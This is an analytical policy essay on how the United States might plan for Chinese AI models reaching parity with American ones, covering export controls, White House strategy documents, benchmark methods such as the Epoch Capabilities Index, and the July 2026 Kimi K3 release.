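# US strategy for a world in which China matches it in AI

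## What AI parity means and why US policy assumes a lead

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2022 the US government has tried to keep American systems ahead, mainly by restricting the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. Critics of that policy, including some who support the restrictions, ask what Washington would do if the best Chinese AI were as good as the best American AI.

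The question became more pressing in July 2026, when the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched its American rivals. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described Washington as unsure how tightly to guard the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese ones at home, and how to get other countries to use American AI. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow. In August, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, complained in the institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* (2026) of "very arbitrary ad hoc governance."

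### Models, chips and the companies that make them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The group changes quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, after several US companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok), now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The main Chinese developers are large technology groups such as Alibaba (Qwen), ByteDance (Doubao), Tencent and Baidu, and a handful of startups, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM). The six leading Chinese firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours,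 a nonprofit that publishes research and podcasts on AI risk.

Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips, used to train and run AI. During training, a developer uses enormous amounts of data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model for millions of users takes additional chips. Kyle Chan, a China specialist who testified to a House committee in April 2026, compared Alibaba's plan to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan attributed the Chinese shortage of compute partly to US restrictions and partly to a lack of capital.

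Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models this way, whereas most top American models stay on their makers' servers, where customers pay to use them. This matters for policy because a government can order a company to shut off a service but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

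Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and any reasoning it displays, and trains its own model to imitate them. The technique is common, but using it on a competitor's model without permission is disputed. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. China's government calls the American accusations of improper copying unfounded, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

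### Four kinds of parity

Parity is a state in which the best Chinese AI is so close to the best American AI that US policy cannot rely on the difference, even if the models' scores are not equal. A lead, meaning the number of months by which the best US models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, can be real and still too short for its intended use. Six months is a long time for a company selling a product this year but very little for an army that needs several years to put new technology into service. A claim of parity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the parity is in.

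Parity in models would mean that each side's best systems were about equally capable. Parity in compute would mean that China had about as much computing power as the United States to train and run them, which is a long way off. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of seven to one. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at about 16 to one. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since Epoch AI counts chips by the country where they end up and Chinese firms also rent chips in third countries.

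Military parity depends on how armed forces use the models they have. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months is effectively meaningless on the battlefield, because armies take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted in the article, thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. If that is right, China could reach military parity while its models still trail, and the United States could keep its military edge after losing its lead in models.

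Parity in economic use would mean that Chinese firms and public services gained about as much from AI as American ones did, whoever had built the most capable model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told the Senate intelligence committee that a country's capacity to spread new technology can predict its long-term growth better than its capacity to invent. Ding (2023) cited an estimate that 93 percent of productivity gains in rich countries come from knowledge that originated abroad. Chinese officials seem to have drawn a similar lesson. Chan writes that they care less about building human-level AI than about putting the technology into factories, hospitals and government offices. In Chan's account, China is competing at once on cheaper models, wider adoption, robots and domestic chips. Recorded Future, a security research firm, expects adoption to decide who benefits from AI, but could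 not establish whether the United States or China was ahead in it.

A country can have one kind of parity without the others because a company can download or imitate a model within months, whereas building data centres, retraining armies and reorganising businesses take years. American debate often confuses these kinds of parity. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, concludes that much of the talk of China "catching up" rests on strengths that have little to do with frontier models. In one of Qian's examples, commentators infer that China's models will soon pull ahead because the country generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But industry consumes almost two-thirds of that power, and electricity cannot replace the chips China lacks. Qian's warning is fair for models, but it has less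 force for economic or military parity, which depends on adoption.

### The reasoning behind US policy

The present US aim dates from a speech on technology that Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, gave on 16 September 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had previously worked on a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. Less than a month later, the administration announced controls that CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes as designed to freeze China's advanced chip production and supercomputing. In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf called the speech "a transformational document".

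The Trump administration has loosened some of the chip rules but kept the aim of maintaining the US lead. Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, Trump said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

Sullivan's sentence about the largest possible lead concerned chips. The argument that extends it to AI models and national security has four steps, each of which can fail separately. Training a frontier model requires large numbers of advanced chips. Export controls, the US rules that limit which chips, chipmaking machines and related services may reach China, keep those chips scarce there. The scarcity keeps Chinese models behind, and the resulting US lead makes the United States more secure.

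Few people dispute that chip supply limits training, but developers can partly make up for a shortage. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers estimate Chinese models should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but the actual gap is about half that. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap and is worth as much to Chinese developers as four times the chips. Chan doubts that copying explains their progress and gives more credit to the developers' own work, including genuine advances they have published in making models cheaper to train and run. On either account, a chip shortage slows Chinese companies, but we can't infer from the shortage alone by how much.

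US controls limit chips because every high-end chip in the world has some connection to American technology, and China lacked equivalent substitutes when the 2022 rule appeared. This lets Washington restrict even chips that foreign companies make in foreign factories, according to the legal note *United States Announces Export Controls*. Even so, 80,000 Hours estimates that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, through legal purchases, smuggling and rental abroad.

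Even people who favour the controls disagree about whether they preserve a lead, and for how long. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says in PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?* that he considers them the government's only lever for slowing China down. Chan agrees that they slow China in the near term, but adds that they have pushed Beijing into an all-out effort to make its own chips, which may speed up China's chip industry in the long run.

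The last link, from lead to security, gets the least scrutiny, perhaps because people mean different things by it. One purpose of the controls is to keep advanced American chips away from the Chinese military, as The Straits Times notes. That purpose would survive parity in models, since an army without chips cannot run many copies of even an excellent model. Trump's remark implies a more ambitious goal, winning a race. That goal makes sense only if a lead at the right moment can become a decisive advantage, large enough for a state to impose its will on the others. *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, denies that AI has any threshold at which a lead becomes decisive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a lead for almost the opposite reason. He argues that American companies should slow the development of frontier models so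 that safety work can keep up, and that they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

These purposes call for leads of different lengths, and nobody has said how long any of them should be. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard repeatedly that tighter controls would put the United States far enough ahead to feel comfortable about slowing down, but no one had a clear answer when asked how far that was. Sullivan's older rule of a couple of generations at least gave officials a number they could measure the lead against. The goal of a lead "as large as possible" provides no such number, so officials following it would respond to a shrinking lead with more of the same measures, whether the lead was eighteen months or two months. Later sections therefore concentrate on two of the links, that controls preserve a lead and that a lead gives security.

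### From years to months

Estimates of the US lead have fallen considerably since the policy began. In 2022 some experts put American technology three years or more ahead, Chow recalls. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the lead at two to three years in May 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Google CEO Says US Is 'Two or Three Years Ahead'*. By the autumn of 2026 his estimate was about six months, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *Google前執行長：儘管技術落後美國六個月 但大陸正贏得AI大戰*. Western experts generally gave the same figure that September, Volz and Metz (2026) found in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*. The decline has not been smooth, and estimates made at about the same time disagree. In the spring of 2026 a Stanford University report called the gap "effectively closed", while US government testers placed the best Chinese model they had examined some eight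 months behind. In September Trump claimed a lead of a year to a year and a half, according to the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg's *САЩ и Китай влизат в нов етап на битката за ИИ*. At the end of November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap could be widening again, to as much as nine months, as Washington tightened the rules on renting chips and American companies defended their models against distillation. Most of these numbers are informed guesses, but all the 2026 figures except Trump's are under a year. US policy took a lead of years for granted in 2022; with the estimated lead now down to months, a government could reasonably plan for parity in models without predicting that it will happen.

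### What counts as a strategy

Complaints that Washington has "no strategy" are hard to judge without saying what a strategy contains. A workable one has at least five parts: an aim, assumptions, means, triggers and someone responsible. The aim is the condition the government wants to bring about or keep. Assumptions are the beliefs on which the plan depends, written down so that people can notice when one turns out to be false. Means are the laws, money, staff and equipment needed to carry out the plan. A trigger is a measurable event, fixed in advance, that starts a planned action. A named office or official needs the authority to act when the trigger occurs.

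A hypothetical government plan might aim to keep hospitals and power companies running after a Chinese open-weight model becomes as good at finding software flaws as the best American one. The plan might assume that such a model will arrive six months after its American equivalent, and that attackers will use it within days of its release. Its means could be money for repairs and early access to American models for the people who defend the networks. The trigger might be a score on a government test, and one agency would run the test and have standing authority to order the repairs.

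A plan that lacks any of these parts fails in a predictable way. If nobody has written down the assumption of a six-month lead, nobody is obliged to revise the schedule when the lead turns out to be three months. Without a trigger, officials will argue about whether parity has arrived while attackers are already at work. If nobody is responsible for acting on the trigger, officials will meet instead of acting. Even a long list of sensible measures is not yet a strategy in this sense, and neither is a forecast or a proposal that no government has adopted.

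## Whether Washington has a plan for parity

The Trump White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) defines a strategy as "a concrete, realistic plan that explains the essential connection between ends and means," which is close to the definition above. It dismisses American strategies since the Cold War as laundry lists of wishes. Any public plan the administration has for parity in AI should be in that document, in the AI plan published four months earlier, or in the technology strategy of August 2026, but none of them contains one. The technology strategy comes closest, and it at least considers what happens if an adversary gains the advantage.

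### What the official documents assume

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a set of recommendations to federal agencies. In its preface, Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction's three signatories promise a "roadmap to victory". They are Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. In a White House press release (2025), Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable".

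Officials who have called victory non-negotiable can't easily publish a plan for coming second. Thinking of AI as a race makes this harder. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the administration for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". If AI is such a contest, parity means only that nobody has won yet, and the only sensible response is to go faster. Some of the administration's recommendations would still help at parity. One is a centre led by the Department of Homeland Security where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about AI threats. But the recommendation is the same whatever the size of the American lead, so it doesn't require anyone to do anything differently as the lead shrinks.

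The National Security Strategy of November 2025 rests on a similar belief. The White House considers American economic and technological preeminence the surest long-term way to prevent a large war, and counts AI among the fields that will decide future military power. Elsewhere, the strategy allows for a weaker American position. It describes the American and Chinese economies as near-peers. It aims to deter a war over Taiwan "ideally by preserving military overmatch", but also sets the more modest goal of a force that can deny aggression anywhere along the First Island Chain, the islands running from Japan to the Philippines, with allies doing much more of the work. It sets no such fallback goal for AI.

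The US intelligence agencies published their annual threat assessment in March 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). AI was a major theme (Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026), and the agencies named China as the most prominent competitor (Kozlowskyj, *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, 2026). Analysts write these assessments to inform officials, not to commit them to anything, so the assessment is a reasonable place to look for the assumptions behind a plan, but not for the plan itself.

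In August 2026, the White House published its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, a document that the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act requires the president's science office to submit after each National Security Strategy. *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (Willrich, 2026) reports that no administration had published one under this name since 1995. The strategy sets a goal of "technological resilience". This means, in part, that an adversary's advances should be very unlikely to stop the United States protecting its vital interests. The strategy describes resilience as "a form of hedging" against technical change that upsets strategic stability or gives an adversary the advantage. AI is first on its list of technologies that might bring such change, because officials think artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things a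 person can, could create new kinds of threat.

But for AI, the hedge is partly circular. The White House proposes to protect against a surprise breakthrough in a transformative technology mainly by leading in that technology. That advice, though sound for a country that is ahead, doesn't help once a rival has caught up.

Other parts of the strategy would still work at parity. It draws a lesson from nuclear weapons, where submarines, land-based missiles and bombers have different weaknesses, so no single breakthrough defeats all three. It calls for similar redundancy in critical infrastructure, with back-ups in other places, in reserve or built on different technology, so that a system under attack degrades gradually instead of failing all at once. The strategy also accepts that "cooperative mutual restraint" can serve American interests better than competition, although its examples are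 biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction in space. And it warns against contests in which a capable adversary can answer American moves with less effort than the moves require. Distillation arguably makes frontier AI such a contest, but the White House does not make that connection.

The strategy calls for "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space, but only "competitive advantage" in military AI. The difference may be an accident of drafting, but "competitive advantage" is still a much smaller ambition than the unchallenged dominance Trump had demanded thirteen months earlier.

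The table sets the three policy documents against the five parts of a workable strategy.

| | White House AI Action Plan, July 2025 | White House National Security Strategy, November 2025 | White House science and technology strategy, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Global dominance in AI | Preeminence, as a way to prevent war | Military advantage, plus resilience if technology shifts |
| Assumption about the lead | The race is America's to win | The advantage exists and research can preserve it | Timing and effects are uncertain; leading reduces surprise |
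| Means | Recommendations to federal agencies | Research, alliances, trade and investment | Research funding, redundancy, investment screening, export controls |
| Trigger if the lead goes | None | None | None, only "ongoing" assessments |
| Who acts | Agencies, recommendation by recommendation | Nobody named for a lost AI lead | Science office and National Security Council coordinate; agencies carry out |

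The assessments in the last column are the closest thing to a trigger for action. The White House wants to use them to decide where to compete, where to deny an adversary an advantage and where to seek restraint. Those are the right decisions for a parity plan, but no one is required to make them by a set date or in response to any measurement.

### A missing plan or a muddled policy

The plainest call for a parity plan came before any of these documents. In June 2025, the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum and Adam Segal, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States should prepare to lose the AI competition, according to Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025). They wanted Washington to keep trying to stay ahead, but also to plan for a world in which Chinese models were better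 than American ones, or merely as popular.

Their proposals mostly concern which models people use. For example, American companies should make it easy to switch between models, and should use a weaker but trusted model to check the answers of a stronger Chinese one. American hospitals could use a Chinese diagnostic model, with safeguards for patients' data, if it were far more accurate than any American one. This is a serious plan for using AI in the economy under parity, but it offers very little to military commanders or people defending power grids. The White House published its roadmap to victory a month after the essay appeared.

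More hawkish commentators have raised the question too. The Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) starts from the question "What happens if China wins?" and finds the consequences of losing less clear than the risk. The commentary also appears on the website of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing.

Most of the critics who spoke up in the summer of 2026 were complaining about something other than the lack of a plan for parity. Thierer called the situation "the worst of all worlds" and told a Washington Post service, in remarks that the R Street Institute republished, that Congress had provided no statutory guidance while the states had produced 1,800 AI bills, many of which would affect frontier models. The Post, not Thierer, wrote that Washington "has not settled on a coherent plan". Thierer objects to improvised rules, and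 presumably would even if the American lead were five years. Fedasiuk's remark that nobody knew what was going on came days after the lead had, in Chow's words, "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". But the policy questions in that article, such as whether to restrict Chinese models at home, also need answers however long the lead is.

Chris McGuire, who supports the chip controls, worked on technology in Biden's National Security Council for almost three years. In the CFR podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he told Sebastian Mallaby that he could find no "coherent strategy" behind the Trump administration's decisions. It had blocked sales of one Nvidia chip, the H20, to China in April 2025, reversed itself in July and agreed in December to sell China a more advanced one, the H200. It had also stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule on data centres around the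 world without repealing or replacing it. McGuire wants Washington to consistently pursue the old goal of "as large of a lead as possible". He never asks what it should do if the lead is gone. He comes closest when he discusses small open-weight models that could do dangerous things on an ordinary computer, a problem for which he thinks the country has no good answers yet.

The other CFR conversation, *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* (July 2026), deals with parity directly. Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, was not alarmed by the prospect of a next Kimi model exactly as good as Claude. He told Mallaby that hackers at China's Ministry of State Security would have between a tenth and a hundredth as many chips to run it on. Mallaby, who had supported the controls in 2022 but had since come to doubt them, complained that he saw "no strong vision" of how the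 administration would extend its new concern for AI safety to Chinese models.

Few supporters of export controls say outright that Washington lacks a plan for parity. McGuire says the policy is muddled, and Schneider thinks the advantage in chips would survive parity. But a future administration could correct every inconsistency McGuire lists and still have no plan for a Chinese model catching up. By his account, the Biden team was consistent. It expected compute to decide the contest, so it restricted chips and sought the longest lead it could get. He describes no fallback in case that failed.

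### The case against planning for parity

Officials could answer that they do have a plan, which is to keep the lead. McGuire supplies the best argument for this. He told Mallaby that in 2022 some of his colleagues were certain that more compute would keep producing better models, while others, perhaps including him, thought it only a strong possibility. They agreed on the controls anyway, because the policy looked worthwhile in either case. By the same reasoning, a long lead is still better than a short one however capable AI becomes, so work that slows China down is never wasted, whereas a parity plan would be if the controls succeed. McGuire expects the controls to constrain China more as training takes more chips, and thinks it possible that by 2027 or 2028 China will not have enough compute at home to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

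McGuire may be right about that, but his own account of the present lead is a good argument for preparing for parity anyway. Mallaby suggested to him that a lead of three to six months might matter less than how quickly each country puts AI to use. McGuire replied that faster adoption could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months, but he did not claim that the United States had one. He added that if China reached the same level of technology and also deployed it faster, the United States would be behind. It is odd to have no plan for that. Preparation would be useful even if the lead held, because repaired software protects a hospital against criminals using older open-weight models as well as against a Chinese intelligence service using the best current one.

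Schneider offers a different defence, which is that parity in models may come but matter less than people fear. He reckons that the rest of the world has ten or twelve times as much compute as China, and he expects a similar ratio for the next five years because chip factories are easy to count and slow to build. If he is right, the United States and its allies could run far more copies of an equally good model, for defence as well as attack. Mallaby raised two difficulties. American cloud companies can run Chinese open-weight models on American chips, so a compute shortage in China does not limit who uses them. And an attacker who can try many times needs to succeed only once. The cyber specialists Schneider talks to expect "a really awkward two or three years" before defenders get the problem under control. A parity plan could sensibly assume the same, and would then need to set out who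 does what during that period.

Publishing a plan could also do harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance", and that the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails on AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If Bessent is right, an official American document about parity would give Chinese negotiators a reason to wait. It might also do damage at home. Sacks, in Mallaby's summary, argues that because the United States can't slow China down, it shouldn't slow itself down. If a government paper treated parity as likely, a chip company could cite it to argue, similarly, that it shouldn't give up sales to protect a lead the country will lose anyway.

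These are guesses about how people would react, and some evidence points the other way. In August the White House wrote openly about hedging against an adversary's advantage, and in the same document promised to strengthen export controls. Calls for franker scenarios also come from people who show no sign of resignation. A critique of the intelligence assessment in The National Interest (2026) praised the agencies for focusing on threats from China and its partners, but faulted them for hedging on the most likely course of a Taiwan crisis. A war plan for Taiwan is not a signal to Beijing that the Pentagon expects to lose the island. The worry applies more to a document that predicts when parity will arrive than to one that sets out what officials will do if a Chinese model passes a given test.

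Finally, Washington may have plans that the public can't see. Governments classify their war plans, and officials may well have studied Chinese parity in papers that will stay secret for decades. A rough test came in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to a few chosen users. Bessent and Jerome Powell, the head of the Federal Reserve, summoned Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. The administration, which had wanted AI companies to release their products quickly, began holding models back. Mallaby thought that as late as March, its officials would have called anyone who predicted this "nuts". Schneider thought that even a spy who had read every White House email beforehand would not have predicted the change.

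Neither man knows what is in the classified files. Still, the scramble is hard to reconcile with a prepared plan, and it concerned an American model whose maker was cooperating. An open-weight Chinese model of the same ability would leave officials with less time and no cooperating developer to contact. A secret plan can work for military operations and intelligence, but banks and water companies cannot follow instructions they have never received.

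### Who would write it

No single department is in charge of the problem. The Commerce Department runs the export controls and, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests AI models. The Treasury helps screen foreign investment in American technology and restricts American investment in Chinese AI, and Bessent has also taken on AI talks with Beijing. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, buys and fields military AI. Homeland Security would run the centre for sharing threat information. Each would notice a different kind of parity. CAISI might see it in test scores, the export-control office in Chinese chip output and the Pentagon in Chinese exercises, but none is responsible for putting the signs together and declaring that the country's assumptions have changed.

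CAISI, the office best placed to warn about AI models, is also small, and its leadership has been unstable. Schneider put its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with $50 million for its British counterpart, and Mallaby counted two leaders in three months.

Congress could decide by law who is responsible for preparing for parity. It has already ordered one strategy by statute, the August document, in which the White House acknowledges that it needs Congress to authorise and fund much of the work. But on AI, legislators have yet to agree on who should regulate frontier models, let alone who should prepare for Chinese ones.

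The reversals on chips also make it harder in practice to plan for parity, because any plan must assume how much compute China will have. US policy on selling China Nvidia chips changed three times between April and December 2025. McGuire later told Mallaby that officials had approved some H200 sales, but that he did not think any of the chips had arrived.

The reversals reflect a disagreement about the aim. Mallaby sees two coherent positions. The United States could race ahead and use the best models to harden American systems, which is roughly what Sacks wants, or it could slow down and get China to slow down too. By July 2026 the administration was restraining American developers without a settled way of restraining Chinese ones. Supporters of the two positions would write quite different parity plans, so drafting one would force officials to make a choice they have so far put off. *The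 Tech High Ground (2026)*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, suggests an aim that both camps might accept. It argues that the United States has failed if it pulls ahead of China on some measure without making its people more secure or giving them greater opportunity. A government that judged itself by that standard could still have a goal to plan for if it lost its lead in models.

In the August strategy, the White House told the science office and the National Security Council to coordinate a more detailed plan for each critical technology, including AI. The AI plan could cover parity, because the plans must take account of "competitor moves and countermoves", and a Chinese model as good as the best American one would be such a move. The White House set no deadline for the plans and did not say whether it would publish them.

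## Measuring the gap and deciding when parity has arrived

An official with orders to act when China catches up would first have to choose a measurement. In July 2026 the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, used public test scores to estimate how far the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind the best American models. One estimate was about a month and a half, and another was six months. Both calculations are sound, but they use different tests and different ways of converting scores into time.

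### What the main measures compare

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. It can no longer distinguish between good models once they all get nearly every answer right, so analysts combine many benchmarks into one number.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, uses the simplest version. The probability that a model solves a task is

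p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Epoch AI applies the idea to whole benchmarks and adds a slope for each one, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A model can therefore get a score without having taken every test. The price of a single number is that it hides specialists: Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

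On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 162.5, and Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model with 157.3. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data to about the end of 2025, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag was always between four and fourteen months.

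CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one public mathematics benchmark, V4 Pro solved 96% of problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 99%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that favoured American models. V4 Pro also scored 149.2 on the ECI, a level that Epoch AI's trend line for leading models had reached about nine months earlier. This supports CAISI's estimate, although the two measures share some benchmarks and so are not fully independent.

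The company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index, with weights it sets itself. Agent tasks and short coding problems carry 58% of the weight, according to scaling01, who considers the index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points in July. By late November the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, Tom's Hardware reported. Kimi's score was lower because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, not because Moonshot had released a worse model. Nobody can therefore compare November's scores directly with July's, or convert the new 18-point gap into months at the old rate.

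Percentages are the least useful measure of the gap, although newspapers prefer them. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put it at 9% in May and a "record-low 6%" in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%, also as a record low. Stanford and Bloomberg must have been measuring different things, because 6% in June could not have been a record low if the gap had already been 2.7% in March.

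A percentage also depends on where a scale starts. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and 6% below it on the ECI. The 37% has no meaning, but the difference in points on CAISI's scale means that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. Stanford's 2.7% likewise does not show that the gap has "effectively closed". Kimi K3 was only 3% below Fable 5 on the ECI, and that 3% represents more than four months of American progress.

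### Turning points into months

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.17 points a month. The 6.5-month lag that 80,000 Hours gives therefore corresponds to about 7.6 points (6.5 × 1.17).

At the same rate of 1.17 points a month, Fable 5's 5.15-point lead over Kimi K3 in the September data equals 4.4 months, but the error is large. Epoch AI's 90% intervals, 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3, overlap slightly. If the two errors are independent, the difference could be anything from 1.2 to 9.3 points, or roughly one to eight months. The real uncertainty may be somewhat smaller, because the models took many of the same tests and a misjudged benchmark would shift both scores in the same direction.

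The conversion also assumes steady progress, but scores jump when companies release new models. Epoch AI found in the spring of 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of eight points, or four months. At 14 points a year, an eight-point gap would equal almost seven months. The two figures differ partly because the leading score rose unusually fast over the winter, by 6.6 points between mid-December and late April.

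One way to allow for the jumps is to look up when American companies released the models that scored just above and just below the Chinese one. Another is to draw a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. Most of the figures that circulated in July result from different choices of method and index.

| Index and method | Kimi K3's lag at release | Source |
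|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis, trend lines | 2.9 months | scaling01 |
| ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months | scaling01 |
| ECI, average for Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

People who said "weeks" could point to the top row, and people who said "two to three months" could point to the next. "About seven months" was the historical average and did not describe Kimi K3. The ECI rows, which put Kimi K3 four to six months behind, are the better guide to general capability because the index gives more weight to hard tests and depends less on the judgement of whoever picks the tests.

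All these figures measure the time since American models were as good as the Chinese one is now. A defender wants to know how long China will need to match today's best American model, which requires a forecast and is usually a longer period. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and expected a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview was introduced, with a range of about nine to fourteen months. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach an ECI of 160 by that month.

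The figures also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Mythos finished training in January 2026 and Anthropic's staff were using it in February, according to the economics blog Noahpinion, but outsiders first saw it in April. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead to account for such delays, on the view that Chinese developers release their models quickly. The adjustment seems reasonable, but two months is one writer's estimate, and nobody outside the Chinese companies can check what they are holding back.

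The September data are already old because developers in both countries have since released better models. The newest direct comparison, an Epoch AI report cited by Tom's Hardware, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### The Kimi K3 alarm

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten two American models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) in tests by the evaluator Arena. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind those two models. Liu's *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*, for CNN, reported that within two days demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's computers and the company had stopped taking new subscribers. A company can evidently come close to parity in models while lacking the compute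 to serve its own customers.

The claim that China had erased the lead depended heavily on which results people read. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks for its model Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 noted that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work and none tested long documents, biology or hacking. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 well behind the best US models at cyberattacks.

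Dean Ball, a former government adviser, made one of the better early assessments of Kimi K3. Although he now works for OpenAI, a competitor, he thought the model matched "the best public models from Q1 2026" in agent-based coding, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. The ECI data later placed Kimi K3 at almost the same level, between two OpenAI models from February and March.

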